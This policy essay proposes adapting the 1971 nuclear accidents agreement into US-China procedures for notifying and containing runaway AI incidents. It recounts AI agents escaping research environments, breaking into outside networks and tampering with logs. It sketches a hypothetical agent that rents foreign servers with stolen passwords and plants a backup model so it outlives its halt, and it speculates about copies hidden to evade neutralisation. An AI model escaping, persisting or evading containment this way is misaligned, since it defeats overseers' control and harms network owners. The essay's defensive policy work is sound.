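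- **2009.** Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon adviser recalled that the phone "just rang", and officials spoke about 24 hours later.
- **2023.** Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon. His counterpart declined to speak to him, and China's Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", as Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reported.

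Freeman says lower-level Chinese officials wait for a decision from the top partly because information in their system mostly flows downwards, which leaves them little authority to respond. They also risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff would promise to call back when their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen".

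Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by quickly reassuring the other side. Better equipment would not change either view.

The defence line did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because Chinese officials who found an American system attacking their networks would also want to know what Washington intended. But an American notice after such an attack would also resemble the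 calls of 1999 and 2001, when Washington wanted to discuss harm that China blamed on the United States. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, thinks an AI hotline could fail in a politically sensitive incident, as the 2023 call did.

### Current legal deadlines

Each government has to hear about an incident before it can send a notice. The table compares the main rules on AI and cybersecurity incidents with the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which governments report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO).

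| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
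| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The same |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | The developer discovers it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | The developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that it happened |
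| Both state laws | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
| China's cybersecurity rules | A "relatively major" or worse incident affecting critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The network operator learns of it |
| China's cybersecurity rules | The same level of incident at a central government body | 2 hours | The same |
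| China's cybersecurity rules | The same level of incident at any other network operator | 4 hours | The same |
| International Health Regulations | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | 24 hours | The government has assessed it |

The EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can choose to sign. They start when a company learns that its model was involved, so in the Hugging Face case they would have started only when OpenAI made the connection. The health regulations also allow a delay before the deadline starts, but they limit it by giving governments 48 hours to assess urgent reports.

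The two state laws also have narrow triggers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose definitions closely follow California's, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the copy would therefore have no deadline under the state laws, although that is when a warning could do the most good. The EU code would require the developer to report the theft within five days.

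China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules mainly apply to the operators of damaged networks. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* defines an incident as harm to networks, systems or data that adversely affects the country, society or the economy. If a Chinese company's model escaped and harmed only a business in Ohio, the company could plausibly argue it had nothing to report.

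### From developer to rival government

Suppose a developer discovers a serious incident that poses no imminent danger to life. The table adds up how long the news might take to reach the other government if everyone used all the time the law allows. No law sets a deadline for the steps marked with an asterisk, so those figures are guesses.

| Step | American developer, California deadline | American developer, New York deadline | Chinese network operator |
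|---|---|---|---|
| Company tells its regulator | 15 days | 3 days | 4 hours |
| Regulator tells the national government | 1 day* | 1 day* | 1 hour |
| National government tells its rival | 1 day* | 1 day* | 3 days* |
| Total after discovery | 17 days | 5 days | 3 days 5 hours |

If the company also took a week to discover the incident, the American totals would rise to 24 and 12 days. Most leading American developers will probably have to meet New York's deadline from January, because the act covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state.

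The guess of one day for an American regulator may be too optimistic. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, California's emergency office "may" send reports to the federal government, but it must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and national security. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also leaves the decision to the state office, so either office could lawfully keep a report to itself. A company can call a federal agency the same day, but these laws do not require it to.

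China's domestic reporting is quick. According to the regulator's explanation in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), provincial authorities must pass the two most serious classes of incident to the national regulator within an hour. For critical infrastructure, the receiving authority has half an hour. Delay is more likely afterwards, while leaders decide what to tell Washington. The two governments' September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give no time limit for that step.

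The United States could therefore speed up its notices most by requiring developers to report serious incidents directly to a federal agency within hours. To speed up its own, China would need to let officials send a notice before its leaders have decided on a full response.

### Prearranged messages and early notices

A message that leaders have approved in advance might help with Beijing's problem. Karson and Koh's standard template could serve this purpose, and *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, published by their think tank, IAPS, recommends a text-based one. One model is the form for reporting serious incidents that the European Commission published for companies in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025).

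A notification template with agreed wording in English and Chinese would save translation time, but its political benefit could be greater. Leaders could approve the template once, in a quiet period, and let officials fill it in and send it without further approval. It is far from certain that Chinese leaders would delegate this much.

The first message should not have to explain the cause. It could give only:

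- when and where the activity began, as far as the sender knows;
- what kinds of systems it is affecting;
- what the sender has done to stop it;
- what remains unknown, and when the next update will come.

Both China and the EU already accept incomplete first reports from companies. A Chinese operator that cannot establish the cause in time may send the basic facts and add the rest within 24 hours. It then sends a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. A signatory of the EU code can leave the root cause out of its first report, but must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The health regulations likewise cover outbreaks of unknown cause and require governments to keep sending information after the first notice.

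Four weeks between updates would be far too long in a crisis between two nuclear powers. It seems more sensible to send updates daily until the system has stopped, even when nothing has changed.

Some early notices will describe incidents that turn out to be minor. The health regulations allow for this by requiring notice of events that "may" be emergencies.

### Duty officers and routine use

Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so working hours in one capital fall mostly at night in the other. Each side would need a duty officer around the clock, with a technical specialist on call. The officer would also need some authority, since Sedney's experience shows that reaching someone who can only promise to check is little help.

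Ruhl's proposed text-based line would reduce the authority needed to acknowledge a message. As Freeman and McFarland describe it, the line could include a way to confirm receipt without formally replying, which a junior officer could use without committing the government to anything. The sender would know that the message had arrived, but not whether leaders had read or believed it.

The record of the defence line suggests that routine use, which supporters of an AI channel often recommend, is not enough to keep a channel working. It keeps the equipment and staff ready but doesn't make leaders willing to talk. Sedney said that Chinese staff answered American test calls and accepted holiday greetings but avoided anything sensitive. Pacific Forum found that the two militaries used the line regularly for routine business but apparently not when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone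 in 2016.

Routine messages may build a stronger habit if they contain something the recipient wants, as American and Russian missile launch notices do and holiday greetings do not. For AI, the two governments could exchange accounts of minor incidents and near misses.

The two countries could also share software flaws that AI has found. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate 12 topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The poll was small and limited to Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but both countries depend on much of the same open-source software. The main danger of sharing flaws is that a government could exploit one before everyone had fixed it.

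### Where slow problems belong

Karson and Koh would keep slow problems out of the incident channel because they need sustained work, while an emergency line is meant to get people to act at once. A regular meeting could deal with them instead. A presentation in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notice of a specific incident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a forum for agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterwards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between government technical experts, without either side having to trade concessions for information.

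It makes sense to report some incidents over an urgent line and leave others for the next meeting. The urgent line should carry news that could help the recipient reduce the harm by acting within the next few days, regardless of how quickly the incident developed. Suppose a developer discovers that somebody stole a model three months ago. The theft has developed slowly, but the thief could use the copy tomorrow, so the warning is urgent on the day of discovery.

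Officials may be tempted to save an embarrassing incident for a meeting that is months away, so the meetings would need to be frequent, perhaps monthly. The meetings would also be easy to cancel, and China suspended several dialogues with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. If that happened again, the two governments should be able to send the reports meant for these meetings in writing, marked as not urgent.

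## Safeguards and rendering harmless, applied to AI

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement covers each government's own safeguards, and the second sentence of Article 2 covers making a weapon harmless. Both deal with the danger itself, since even prompt notice does not stop a runaway AI system. They are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, because companies run most AI systems and one that escapes may end up on computers in the other country.

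### Article 1 for private companies

The simplest AI version of Article 1 would keep the old formula:

> Each Party undertakes to maintain and improve, as it deems necessary, its arrangements to prevent AI systems under its control from acting without authorisation.

"Under its control" would cover military and intelligence systems but not the models that broke into Hugging Face, which the US government never controlled. Covering those models would require the wording "developed or operated within its jurisdiction". Each government would then be promising how companies will behave, and could keep that promise only if it had some power over them. The promise should cover hosting companies too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

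The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. The federal government has improvised, using export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. But blocking a release is different from ordering a company to stop a system in an emergency. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

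Beijing can intervene more easily. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

An AI version of Article 1 might be most useful for making each government find out whether any of its officials can order a company to stop a system, and give someone that power if none of them can.

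### Safeguards in place by late 2026

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Each policy says which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what protections it will add if a model has them. These policies are not very dependable as promises. Twenty companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited the collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind the others.

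These policies can also fail to cover the systems most likely to escape. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage in July.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls on research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still limit the damage. The company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break out, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

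The company can also stop research jobs centrally. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on its research computers, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs continuing permission to run, and if Control Room fails, the output stops. This makes it perhaps the closest thing in AI to the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

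The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it cannot reach programs an agent has left running elsewhere.

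OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It acknowledges that full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, are still an aspiration.

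Outsiders can check some of this. In October Anthropic gave access much like an employee's to six staff members of METR, one of the groups that studied the July intrusion. OpenAI announced in November that it would host assessors from METR and three other organisations. Both companies let the assessors publish their findings but can redact confidential material.

In China, much of the preparation is government emergency planning. Official guidelines issued in September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They follow the four phases China uses for floods and epidemics: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, because most current rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers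 had published results of their risk evaluations.

### What a self-judged promise is worth

Both governments could sign the simple version of Article 1 now without changing anything. That carries some risk, because officials might cite the promise when asked why they had not passed a law.

The promise would still help a little. A government that had made it could hardly dismiss a question about its companies' safeguards as interference in its internal affairs. The promise would also partly meet China's demand, made through its state broadcaster, that any rules bind American companies too.

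The promise would be worth more if each government also had to report a few specific facts every year, such as:

- which official can order a developer or host to stop a system;
- which companies that power covers;
- how long a complete stop took in the most recent drill, counting from the first alert;
- when somebody outside the company last tested the arrangements.

These would be self-reports, but a later incident could show that they were wrong. If Washington had reported that its developers could stop a runaway agent within minutes and one then ran for hours, Beijing would have good reason to ask why.

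Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had floated a looser idea, in which American and Chinese AI companies would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considered self-policing inadequate after the July incidents. It seems weaker than even a self-judged promise by governments, because no official would have to answer for the result.

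### What a government can share with its rival

The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on controlling models. It argues that this could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open models that people use worldwide. It limits the proposal to safety research because of China's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

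The argument is strongest for methods of containing and stopping models. A Chinese developer that copied the idea of a central halt system would gain almost no commercial or military advantage, and OpenAI has already published the idea. The argument is weaker for alignment, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product and probably a better weapon, although the Center for American Progress says that better alignment gives no long-term competitive advantage. Sharing some alignment methods would therefore help a rival, but it might also make the rival's models less likely to escape.

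Both governments have good reason to keep some details secret. A description of exactly what a monitor looks for could help an attacker evade it or end up in the next model's training data. A government can describe the principle, the speed of the response and the results of drills without revealing those details.

### Making software harmless

A lost bomb is a single object, whereas a runaway agent may involve a model on one company's computers, programs on another's and stolen passwords for several more. Making it harmless takes at least four kinds of work:

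- **stopping jobs**, so that the model no longer produces instructions;
- **cancelling access**, including accounts, passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in;
- **removing copies** of the model and any programs the agent has left behind;
- **warning hosts and victims**, who may otherwise restart an infected machine or restore the agent from a backup.

Stopping the agent abruptly can itself cause harm. If the agent has taken over a hospital's scheduling system or part of a power grid, people need to be ready to run that system before anyone cuts the agent off.

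*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials reconnect networks after containing a system but before neutralising it, the system can operate freely again. A capable system might prepare for this by hiding pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them when the emergency seems over. No known system has done anything so elaborate, but much simpler copies would also be hard to clear. If an agent had left 20 copies and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each, they would have only about a 36% chance of finding them all.

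It is also harder to prove that an AI system has been rendered harmless than to prove that a missile has. Frankel's post-launch destruct device would have produced an explosion that the target country could see. A government can show that it has deleted a file, but not that no other copy exists.

### An American agent on Chinese servers

Suppose an American company's AI agent, working on an ordinary programming task, comes across stolen passwords and uses them to rent 20 servers from a cloud provider in Hangzhou. On the servers it installs programs that search for poorly protected networks, and an openly available Chinese model to direct those programs if the company's own model becomes unreachable. Then it starts breaking into Chinese freight companies.

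The company notices the intrusions at 10 p.m. in Washington, which in winter is 11 a.m. the next day in Beijing. Its staff halt their own model within a minute, but the intrusions continue because the open model in Hangzhou takes over, using the notes the agent left for it.

| Task | What the American side can do | What needs someone in China |
|---|---|---|
| Stop jobs | Halt the company's own model | Shut down the open model in Hangzhou |
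| Cancel access | Cancel the company's keys and any American accounts | Close the rented accounts and change the freight companies' passwords |
| Remove copies | List the server addresses in the company's logs | Search the disks and trace where the programs went next |
| Warn victims | Identify some of them from the logs | Reach all of them, including any the logs missed |
| Check the result | Watch for signs of the agent on American networks | Inspect the machines |

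The United States cannot finish any of these tasks alone, even with a perfect halt system and a completely honest government. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), written after unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing that April, argues more generally that AI presents risks neither country can manage by itself.

The company could write directly to the cloud provider, as security teams often do about hacked servers. That might be the quickest step, if the provider trusted an email from a sender it didn't know. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, could reach more of the victims and would be harder to ignore.

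If the company had known about the backup model, it might have wanted to halt its own model at the same moment the provider disconnected the servers. Gruetzemacher recommends that governments agree in advance how to carry out simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. The provider should also copy the disks before wiping them, because both governments will want evidence of what happened.

### Acting without permission

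If Beijing did not answer, American officials might consider breaking into the Hangzhou servers and deleting the agent themselves. They would probably have the skill, but Chinese defenders would see a second American intrusion, this time a deliberate one, into machines they already believed the United States had attacked.

The 2001 articles on state responsibility let a government plead necessity for an otherwise unlawful act only if nothing else could have protected an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The United States could hardly make that plea if it had not first asked China for help.

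An operation against the PlugX malware shows how consent can work. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over an abandoned address that was still receiving connections from infected computers in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent those computers a command to delete the malware, but it let national authorities decide whether to clean up machines in their own countries. The FBI obtained court warrants and removed the malware from more than 4,000 computers in the United States. This approach suited old malware that nobody was actively directing, but it took many months.

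More drastic options would be much harder to reconcile with the 1971 agreement's purpose. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures against a rogue system that has spread around the world: specialised AI tools to fight it, a global internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. A government could in principle use them without anyone's agreement. But producing such a pulse over a large area usually means detonating a nuclear weapon high above it, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for the start of a war.

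### A duty to answer

An AI version of Article 2 therefore has to say what the receiving government will do. It might read as follows:

1. Each government immediately makes every effort to stop a runaway system wherever it has the authority to do so.
2. If part of the system is running in the other country, it sends the addresses and account names needed to find it.
3. The other government replies within six hours, saying whether it will act and what help it needs.
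4. Neither government acts on computers in the other's territory without permission.
5. Both keep reporting new copies until they agree that the incident is over.

The third point is a duty to answer requests for help, which is weaker than a duty to help. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted together with the convention on early notification, is a good precedent. A country that receives a request under the assistance convention must promptly decide whether it can help and say so, but it may refuse. The requesting country directs any help on its own territory. The United States and China are both parties to the assistance convention.

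If one government asked another for help with an AI incident, the work would often take place on the receiving government's soil, so the receiving government should direct it. It should also be free to refuse, because a request could be dishonest. A government might describe a dissident's website or a competitor's server as part of a runaway system to have it shut down.

Even this would go slightly beyond the voluntary channel that Karson and Koh propose, though they leave room for closer coordination later. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that international organisations prepare crisis procedures in advance, which would not need a treaty. It thinks the UN's office for digital technologies could write one for cross-border AI incidents. That might help smaller countries more than the United States and China, which would probably not wait for a UN office during a crisis.

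The two governments would also have to decide when these duties begin. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A workable test might be whether the developer can stop the system on its own. Gruetzemacher places incidents that a developer can easily stop in the lowest of three classes, which does not call for wider restrictions on infrastructure. Under this test, the duties would begin within a minute in the Hangzhou case, when the company halted its model and the intrusions continued.

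Speed would then matter. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough. They recommend regular exercises for developers and closer international coordination. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A joint version with Chinese participants could test whether a request for help would reach someone able to disconnect a server.

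### When a notice exposes a weakness

The notifying government has to reveal some information to get help. Sharing the server addresses in Hangzhou is fairly harmless, but an explanation of how the agent got out might describe a flaw that other American companies have not yet fixed, and Chinese intelligence agencies could use it the same day.

Companies already handle a similar problem by releasing information in stages. Under a disclosure process announced in September, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, while security or legal obligations can delay the details. Those deadlines are far too slow for a runaway agent, but releasing information in stages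 would also work between governments. Beijing needs the addresses and account names at once, but it can wait for a description of the flaw until American companies have repaired it, unless the agent is using the same flaw against Chinese networks.

Staged notices would not solve the problem if the agent had copied the American company's model to Hangzhou. To ask Beijing to remove the copy, Washington would have to reveal where to find the weights of one of the most valuable models in the world. Beijing could promise to delete them, but nobody could check that it had not kept a copy. Some American officials would probably prefer to say nothing and try to delete the copy secretly, even at the risk of a confrontation.

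Developers can make that choice less painful by encrypting the weights beforehand so that only approved chips can use them. A copied file would then be of little use to the agent or Beijing, though encryption would help much less if the agent copied the weights after the company's own machines had decrypted them.

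## Unexplained activity and advance notice of tests, applied to AI

Articles 3 and 4 of the 1971 agreement cover events that look dangerous but may be harmless, such as a strange object on a radar screen or a missile on a test flight. AI versions of these articles could apply even when nobody has lost control of a system.

### Article 3: the observer reports

A direct adaptation of Article 3 might read:

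> Each Party undertakes to notify the other immediately if it detects activity by an unidentified AI system that could create a risk of war between them.

The government that sees the activity sends the notice, so the duty works even if the responsible party is unaware of the activity. Suppose the victim in July 2026 had been a Chinese telecommunications company instead of Hugging Face, and Beijing had feared an American attack. Washington would have had nothing to report under an AI version of Article 2 until OpenAI realised that its models were involved. This draft would have required Beijing to describe what it was seeing, and American officials could then have asked a handful of developers to search their logs. In the actual incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection on the day they compared evidence.

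Sometimes an AI problem in one country is visible to observers in the other. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) describes an interview in which Bessent mentioned an incident where the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An American company was therefore in a position to notice the problem, perhaps before anyone in China did.

Observers also tend to have less to lose by reporting. A victim has to admit to an embarrassing breach, but not to attacking anyone. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion within days, while Google said nothing for weeks about its own model's break-ins.

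The other government's answer could also be more useful than it would have been in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. Officers could check one sensor against another then, but people defending a computer network often have only that network's logs, which the intruder may have altered. The developer's logs are a separate record, although agents tampered with some of those too in July.

This duty could not replace Article 2, because observers miss things. The organisations Anthropic contacted after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins. A government may also prefer to watch an intruder quietly if it suspects a deliberate attack.

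### How many notices would there be?

Large networks produce odd events all day, from mistyped passwords to programs running at unusual hours. Suppose China's monitoring tools record 100,000 such anomalies a day on important networks, and that one of them every 100 days is caused by a foreign AI system doing something that could start a conflict. The base rate of dangerous anomalies is then one in 10 million.

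A detector sorts through the anomalies and catches 99% of the dangerous ones. It also wrongly flags some of the harmless ones, and Beijing sends Washington a notice about everything it flags. The chance that any given notice is about a real danger is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of dangerous anomalies that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless anomalies that it wrongly flags.

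| Harmless anomalies wrongly flagged (*f*) | False notices in 100 days | Chance that a notice is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 50% |

A detector that is right 99% of the time would still lead Beijing to send 1,000 false notices a day. Catching every dangerous anomaly instead of 99% of them would barely change the figures in the table. The detector has to raise far fewer false alarms, but a stricter detector will usually miss more real attacks.

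A notice with a 9% chance of being real could still be well worth sending. Ten wasted messages in 100 days would take some staff time, which is trivial compared with the harm from misreading an attack. If there were 1,000 instead, the duty officers would probably stop reading them.

Human analysts could remove many of the false alarms, as officers did at NORAD. If they dismissed 99.9% of them, the worst case of 1,000 notices a day would fall to one. But checking takes time, and analysts would occasionally dismiss a real attack. They would also need to group related events, since a single intrusion can involve thousands of automated actions but should produce only one notice.

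### Nuclear networks as the trigger

Watching fewer networks reduces false notices just as effectively as building a better detector. Suppose the duty covered only the networks used for nuclear warning and command, and these produced 100 anomalies a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless anomaly in 10,000 would generate about four false notices a year, compared with 3,650 on the wider set of networks. Officials could take four notices a year seriously, even though most would still be false. Real cases should be very rare, and if there were one in ten years, only about 3% of notices would be genuine.

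This seems to be the narrowest trigger that would still be useful. Outsiders have no legitimate reason to be on these networks, so unexplained activity there is more suspicious than it would be at a bank. A mistake could also have far worse consequences. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement already covers interference with missile warning systems and their communications, but China is not a party to the agreement.

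Beijing has at least acknowledged the general danger. AsiaOne reports that Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation. Sisson and Jiang would both restrict AI attacks on nuclear command systems, but either government could accept a duty to report suspicious activity without first accepting those limits.

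A narrower draft might read:

> Each Party undertakes to notify the other immediately if it detects activity in its nuclear warning, command or communications systems that it has not confirmed as authorised, whether or not it knows that an AI system is responsible. The other Party undertakes to acknowledge the notice at once and to say as soon as possible whether it recognises the activity.

Under the 1971 text, operators who confidently misidentified an object arguably had nothing to report. The draft's words "not confirmed as authorised" close that gap. The draft also does not require the observer to decide whether a person or a machine is behind the activity, which may be impossible in the first hour. It has no separate test for the risk of war, because limiting the duty to a few networks should already keep the number of notices down.

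The boundary would be hard to draw because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and neither government would give the other a list of them. Each would have to decide for itself which systems count. The United States would also need to make clear who sends its notices, since Washington divides AI security policy among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne.

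### Revealing what a government can detect

Militaries' main objection would probably be that sending a notice reveals what they can detect. If a Chinese intelligence agency had placed an AI agent in an American command network, the agency would learn from Washington's notice that it needed a stealthier agent.

The lack of a notice would also reveal information. If Washington reliably reported everything it found, the agency could plant an agent, wait a month, and, if no notice came, conclude that nobody had seen it. Washington could make this test less reliable by delaying some notices at random, but a delayed notice would be of little use in a crisis.

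Careful wording could limit what a notice gives away. The notice could list the accounts and server addresses the intruder used, but leave out how the defender found the activity and which machines it monitors. The intruder already knows which accounts and addresses it used, so the list would reveal only that the defender has found them. The list is also most of what an innocent government would need to search its companies' logs.

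Even so, governments would probably report activity that frightened them and keep quiet about what they took to be ordinary spying. That would breach the draft, but they might still send the most important messages.

### Article 4: what to announce in advance

Article 4 of the 1971 agreement covers planned missile launches that leave national territory in the other country's direction. A comparable duty for AI might read:

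> Each Party undertakes to notify the other in advance of any planned test or exercise in which an AI system will operate beyond its national territory, including on networks in other countries, where the other Party might detect it.

The two governments could also notify each other of AI activities within their own borders. Missile launch notices work well partly because the other side would notice an unannounced launch and could mistake it for an attack. The table applies both criteria to four kinds of AI activity.

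| Activity | Could an outsider mistake it for an attack? | Would an outsider notice a missing announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Test of dangerous capabilities | Only if the system gets out | Only if the system gets out |
| Military exercise with autonomous systems | Yes, especially near the other side's forces | Often, for vehicles; rarely, for software |
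| Release of a powerful model | No, but other people might use the model in attacks | Yes, if the release is public |

Military exercises are the closest match. Radar and satellites can show a group of drones approaching a ship but not whether a person is steering them. A notice could give the exercise's dates and area and explain that the drones will choose their own routes, so that commanders would be less likely to take an odd turn as a sign that someone had ordered an attack. A good precedent is a 1989 agreement under which Washington and Moscow give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers. American and Chinese defence officials also signed a voluntary memorandum in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities, and they could extend it to autonomous systems.

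Outsiders cannot see a test of dangerous capabilities while it stays contained, but an escaped test can look exactly like an attack. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and its models began to reach the internet the next day. If Hugging Face had known about the tests, its investigators would have had an obvious company to call.

Announcing every test would be impractical because a single developer may run more than 100,000 of them. Governments could more practically exchange a standing list of the companies that test AI models' hacking ability, with a contact at each government who can reach those companies at night. The list would reveal little, since most leading developers already publish some results of such tests.

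**Training runs** fail both tests, because training a model sends nothing towards another country and is hard to see from outside. If 100,000 chips each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and spent 40% of that capacity on useful work, they would complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. A satellite could photograph the data centre and measure its heat, but the chips could instead be in use to answer customers' questions that month. A rival might learn from notice of a training run that a stronger model was coming, but the notice would do very little to prevent a false alarm.

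**Releases** are a promising subject for advance notice. Releasing a model is not an attack, but people in many countries may soon use it to find weaknesses in other people's systems. In the interview that Brown describes, Bessent said that Chinese open models may be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and lack guardrails. Even a day's notice would help defenders interpret a sudden increase in attacks. Longer notice would also give them time to fix known flaws, but repairs might take weeks, and a company would be reluctant to give a foreign government its launch date that early.

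### What companies tell their own governments

The US government cannot announce a training run or test that it doesn't know about. For a little over a year, it had a rule under which it would have learned of the largest runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train very large models. The provisional threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they had found in safety tests.

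The Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI testing that works differently. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

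The administration had finalised the voluntary framework by 3 August, but a White House official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In October, Brown reported Bessent as saying that the reviews were still voluntary, though the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns.

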